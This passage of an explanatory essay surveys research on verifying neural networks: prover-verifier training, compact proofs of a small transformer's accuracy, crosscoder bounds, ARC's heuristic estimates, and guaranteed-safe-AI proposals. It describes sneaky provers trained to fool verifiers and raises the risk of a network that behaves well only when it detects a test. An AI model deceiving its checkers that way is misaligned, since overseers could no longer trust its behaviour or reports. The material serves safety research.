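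The sum-check protocol has a proven limit on how often any prover can cheat successfully, while this verifier has only passed certain tests. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack verifiers of different sizes. Verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack after the first round, but those a thousandth of its size could still be fooled until the fourth. A stronger prover or a longer attack might do better. The training also needs problems with known answers, so it can't be applied directly to questions nobody can answer yet.

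Noga Amit and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, trained language models against a hand-written verifier. This is closer to an AI model writing proofs in Lean, because a sneaky prover would then need a bug in the kernel to get a false proof accepted. Kirchner and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the legibility tax, in which one model solves the problem by any method and a second model rewrites the solution for the reader. The second model may produce a different argument, as probably happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. That is harmless if people only want to know whether the answer is right, but a clear solution is then not a record of how the network found the answer.

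### Proving that a small network works

People have to examine a network itself to justify a claim about its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's method from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding that method makes it possible to prove the network's accuracy with less computation than running it on every input.

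They chose the very simple task of outputting the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network is a transformer, the kind behind language models, but has only one layer. There are 64<sup>4</sup> = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to try them all. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights and an argument, written on paper, that for any weights this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. So if the program returns 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of inputs. Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem has the same structure, with one general argument about a program that then runs on each case. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

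All 151 networks use roughly the same method. They give each of the four numbers a weight, called attention, and copy the numbers in proportion to their weights. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 40, 38 and 7, then 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38 and far more than the other two, so the network outputs 40.

Understanding the network's structure lets the program skip most inputs. Take the input 10, 20, 50, 30. The last number matters because the network produces its answer at that position. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right whenever 50 and the final 30 appear with only 10s or only 20s, it is also right when 10 and 20 appear together. Roughly speaking, the mixture can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two numbers would by itself. The program therefore only needs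 to consider three numbers at a time: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64<sup>3</sup> = 262,144 such combinations. The program also reuses many intermediate results, so it needs about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and it still proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

Shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time. They have to bound parts of the network separately, which can waste a lot. Suppose one part contributes −y to a score and another contributes y, give or take 0.1, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is never below −0.1. But separate bounds give −10 for the first part and −0.1 for the second, or −10.1 in total, as if y could be 10 and 0 at once. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can add its average to the first part before taking bounds, and gets −0.1. In the networks, this trick doubles the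 proved accuracy at almost no cost:

| Proof | Operations (rounded) | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Two numbers at a time, with the most simplifications | 2 million | 28.3% |

The team tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds but left less about the network unexplained. Trying every input requires recording 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The proof that takes three numbers at a time leaves about 16,000 numbers to fill in by measurement, and the shorter proofs leave about 4,000 to 8,000. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was stronger when the simplified description fitted the network more closely.

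The advantage over brute force increases with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of five, ten or twenty numbers. With twenty numbers, trying every input would take about 2<sup>70</sup> times as much computation as training GPT-3, but the proof that takes three numbers at a time gave an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. In *40*, an episode of Filan's podcast, Gross said that brute force on twenty numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. By the paper's figures, that estimate is far too low for twenty numbers but would be closer for ten.

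A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, and the proof doesn't identify them. This would matter a great deal if a few of the mistakes could be disastrous. Gross says the proofs are easy to adapt to give certain inputs more weight, though the bounds may get much worse.

He also told Filan that the project began as a search for proofs and turned into a way to grade explanations. If an AI system labels every neuron in a network, the labels may be plausible but wrong, whereas a short proof with a strong bound is much harder to fake.

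### Errors that cancel for no known reason

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was what the paper calls structureless noise. Suppose 10,000 parts of a network each raise or lower a score by 0.01, effectively at random. The contributions mostly cancel and leave a total of around 1 in either direction. But someone who knows only the size of each contribution can't prove a limit below 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Proving a better limit means going through the contributions one by one, which makes the proof long again.

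This happened when Gross and colleagues simplified the four matrices that together determine attention. Each simplification introduced a small error, but the proved limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, some true claims about networks have only very long proofs, just as some theorems do.

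Gross sees no fundamental barrier yet. He suggests retraining networks to suppress noise that does nothing, and replacing random arrangements with systematic ones whose errors are easier to limit. People could then prove things about the retrained network, but it would be a different network from the original.

### Larger networks

Follow-up work has extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with MLP layers, which the first network lacked. Each neuron in these layers applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks that learned to combine permutations of five objects. Every network had the features that two earlier explanations predicted, but attempts to prove good bounds failed for about half of the networks. The researchers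 discovered from these failures that they didn't fully understand those networks. However, a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the bounds may have been too pessimistic.

People had to devise each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a second network that represents the activity in all layers of a model as a combination of features that researchers hope are interpretable. The proof starts from the crosscoder's prediction of the model's output and bounds, layer by layer, how far the real model can deviate from it. These bounds grow quickly with depth. If each layer could triple an existing error, 20 layers could multiply it by about 3.5 billion.

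The paper obtains useful bounds for single MLP layers, but not for any complete model. Some of the error arises because features interact instead of contributing separately. The researchers penalised such interactions when training a crosscoder for a small model that writes children's stories. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, 63% of the layer's reconstructed performance remained, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. This is progress towards shorter proofs, but it also shows how incomplete the original explanation was.

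Other researchers prove narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds parts of image-recognition networks that provably agree with the full network across a continuous range of inputs, not just on the tested images. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a small circuit in a transformer makes the same decisions as a simple reference program. The goal is not to verify whole language models.

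In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked with real but small language models. Researchers often interpret a stand-in network instead of the model because the stand-in's features are easier to label. The interpretation is useful only if the two behave alike. Ladner and Althoff take a sentence and construct a set containing the internal states for many versions of it with synonyms swapped in. A verification program then proves a bound δ on how far any coordinate of the stand-in's output can be from the correct value, for any state in the set.

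For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the proved limits got worse in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger and larger differences, so the verification program's excessive caution wasn't the only cause. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut the proved limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20 for every variation. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 itself is part of the reason, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. The method treats each layer separately because their verification program can't yet handle a whole model.

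### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is looking for something weaker than a proof, called a heuristic argument. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. For the 10,000 contributions of 0.01, it would estimate a total of around 1 instead of allowing for 100. If someone then points out that most of the signs are the same, the estimate has to change, whereas a valid proof never has to be revised in this way.

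A single neuron shows how such an estimate works. Many neurons output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs gives its average output with a typical error of about 0.006. Calculus gives the average without any sampling, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so in a wide network its input also roughly follows a bell curve, and the calculation can continue layer by layer. An accurate calculation must also track correlations between neurons and departures from the bell curve.

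ARC proposed a method of this kind in 2022, but general rules for heuristic arguments proved hard to find. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) discusses the difficulties and suggests modelling the distribution of a network's internal activity instead. In 2025, as *Competing with sampling* explains, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs better than by running it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that for every network architecture, some estimate based on the weights does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture.

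A method that beats random sampling would be most useful for estimating the probability of rare failures. Random tests usually miss these, just as spot checks of a proof usually miss a single bad step. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that methods using a small transformer's internal workings can estimate such probabilities better than random sampling.

In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates that beat sampling for wide networks made only of MLP layers, without running the networks on any input. However, these networks have random weights, so they haven't learned anything. ARC acknowledges in the paper that the method must work on trained networks to be of practical use. ARC has also started a public contest for better estimates, with a prize pool of at least $100,000, but it uses random networks too.

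Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that its plan depends on two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which for a neural network means training the network. He gives the second bet less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

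A simple example makes the first bet more plausible. Suppose a program behaves randomly, and each of a million inputs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an alarm. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 10<sup>434</sup>, so if a real program never triggers the alarm on those inputs, something in it must prevent the alarm. ARC conjectures, roughly, that there is always a short explanation that would let a checker tell such a program from a random one. The explanation would be a kind of certificate, but it wouldn't have to prove that the alarm never goes off. Dunbar (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposes certain wide neural networks as a setting for studying this conjecture.

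Treating parts of a network as independent when they look unrelated is a reasonable compromise for accidental errors, because such parts usually are unrelated. It is riskier for a network that behaves well only when it detects a test, because parts that look independent may work together to produce the bad behavior. An estimate of the risk that misses this connection will be too low. ARC is aware of this problem and wants its estimates to hold up even when training rewards behavior that defeats them.

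### Can people state what they want to prove?

A proof that a network behaves correctly needs a formal definition of correct behaviour. The definition is obvious when the network has to find the largest of four numbers, but less so for a language model. Accuracy at predicting the next token in a collection of texts is easy to define, but a model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice. ARC has the same problem. It wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is low enough, so someone has to define a catastrophe precisely enough for a program to recognise one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that the field's methods help people verify and control a model's behaviour but do not directly settle which behaviour people should want.

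*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by a group that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, is more optimistic. It proposes that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to provide strong evidence of safety, as builders of other safety-critical systems do. The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within that model. The group argues that this could plausibly be done without making the systems uncompetitive.

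A robot arm might be required to move no faster than 25 centimetres a second while a person is within a metre. This rule can be stated formally in terms of time, distance and speed, and a proof that the control software obeys it could be quite short. But the software has to locate people, and it may use a neural network to recognise them in camera images. Nobody has a formal definition of which images show a person. The proof can therefore cover only what happens once the network reports someone nearby, unless the system detects people with something simpler, such as a light barrier.

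Fetzer's objection to program verification also applies here, because a proof about a model of the robot may not hold for the robot itself. If the brakes are worn, the arm may keep moving after the software has stopped it. Engineers can include brake wear in the model, but only if they think of it. They face the same difficulty with bridges and aircraft, and their calculations are still useful. It is much harder to model how millions of people will react to what a chatbot tells them.

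The size of modern networks is another reason for doubt. Gross and colleagues point out that people have verified very few large software projects, and none comparable to a large transformer. Their own proofs lost much of their strength on a single-layer network, and the crosscoder proofs still give no useful bound for a whole language model. These results make it unlikely that developers could soon provide the kind of guarantee the proposal calls for on a leading AI model, though they don't rule out such guarantees.

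Developers can avoid part of the problem by verifying what an AI system produces instead of the system itself. Gross worked on a team that verified encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic. An untrusted AI model could write such code along with a proof that the code meets its specification, just as the bot supplies a proof with its theorem. This works for any product whose important properties people can state, though someone still has to check that the specification captures those properties.

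Restricting an AI system to such outputs would also make it much less useful. Most people use chatbots for advice, explanations and drafts, and it is unclear what a proof that these are safe would state. For example, the same accurate description of how a virus spreads could help a doctor or someone planning an attack, so no definition of safety based on the text alone could separate the two cases.
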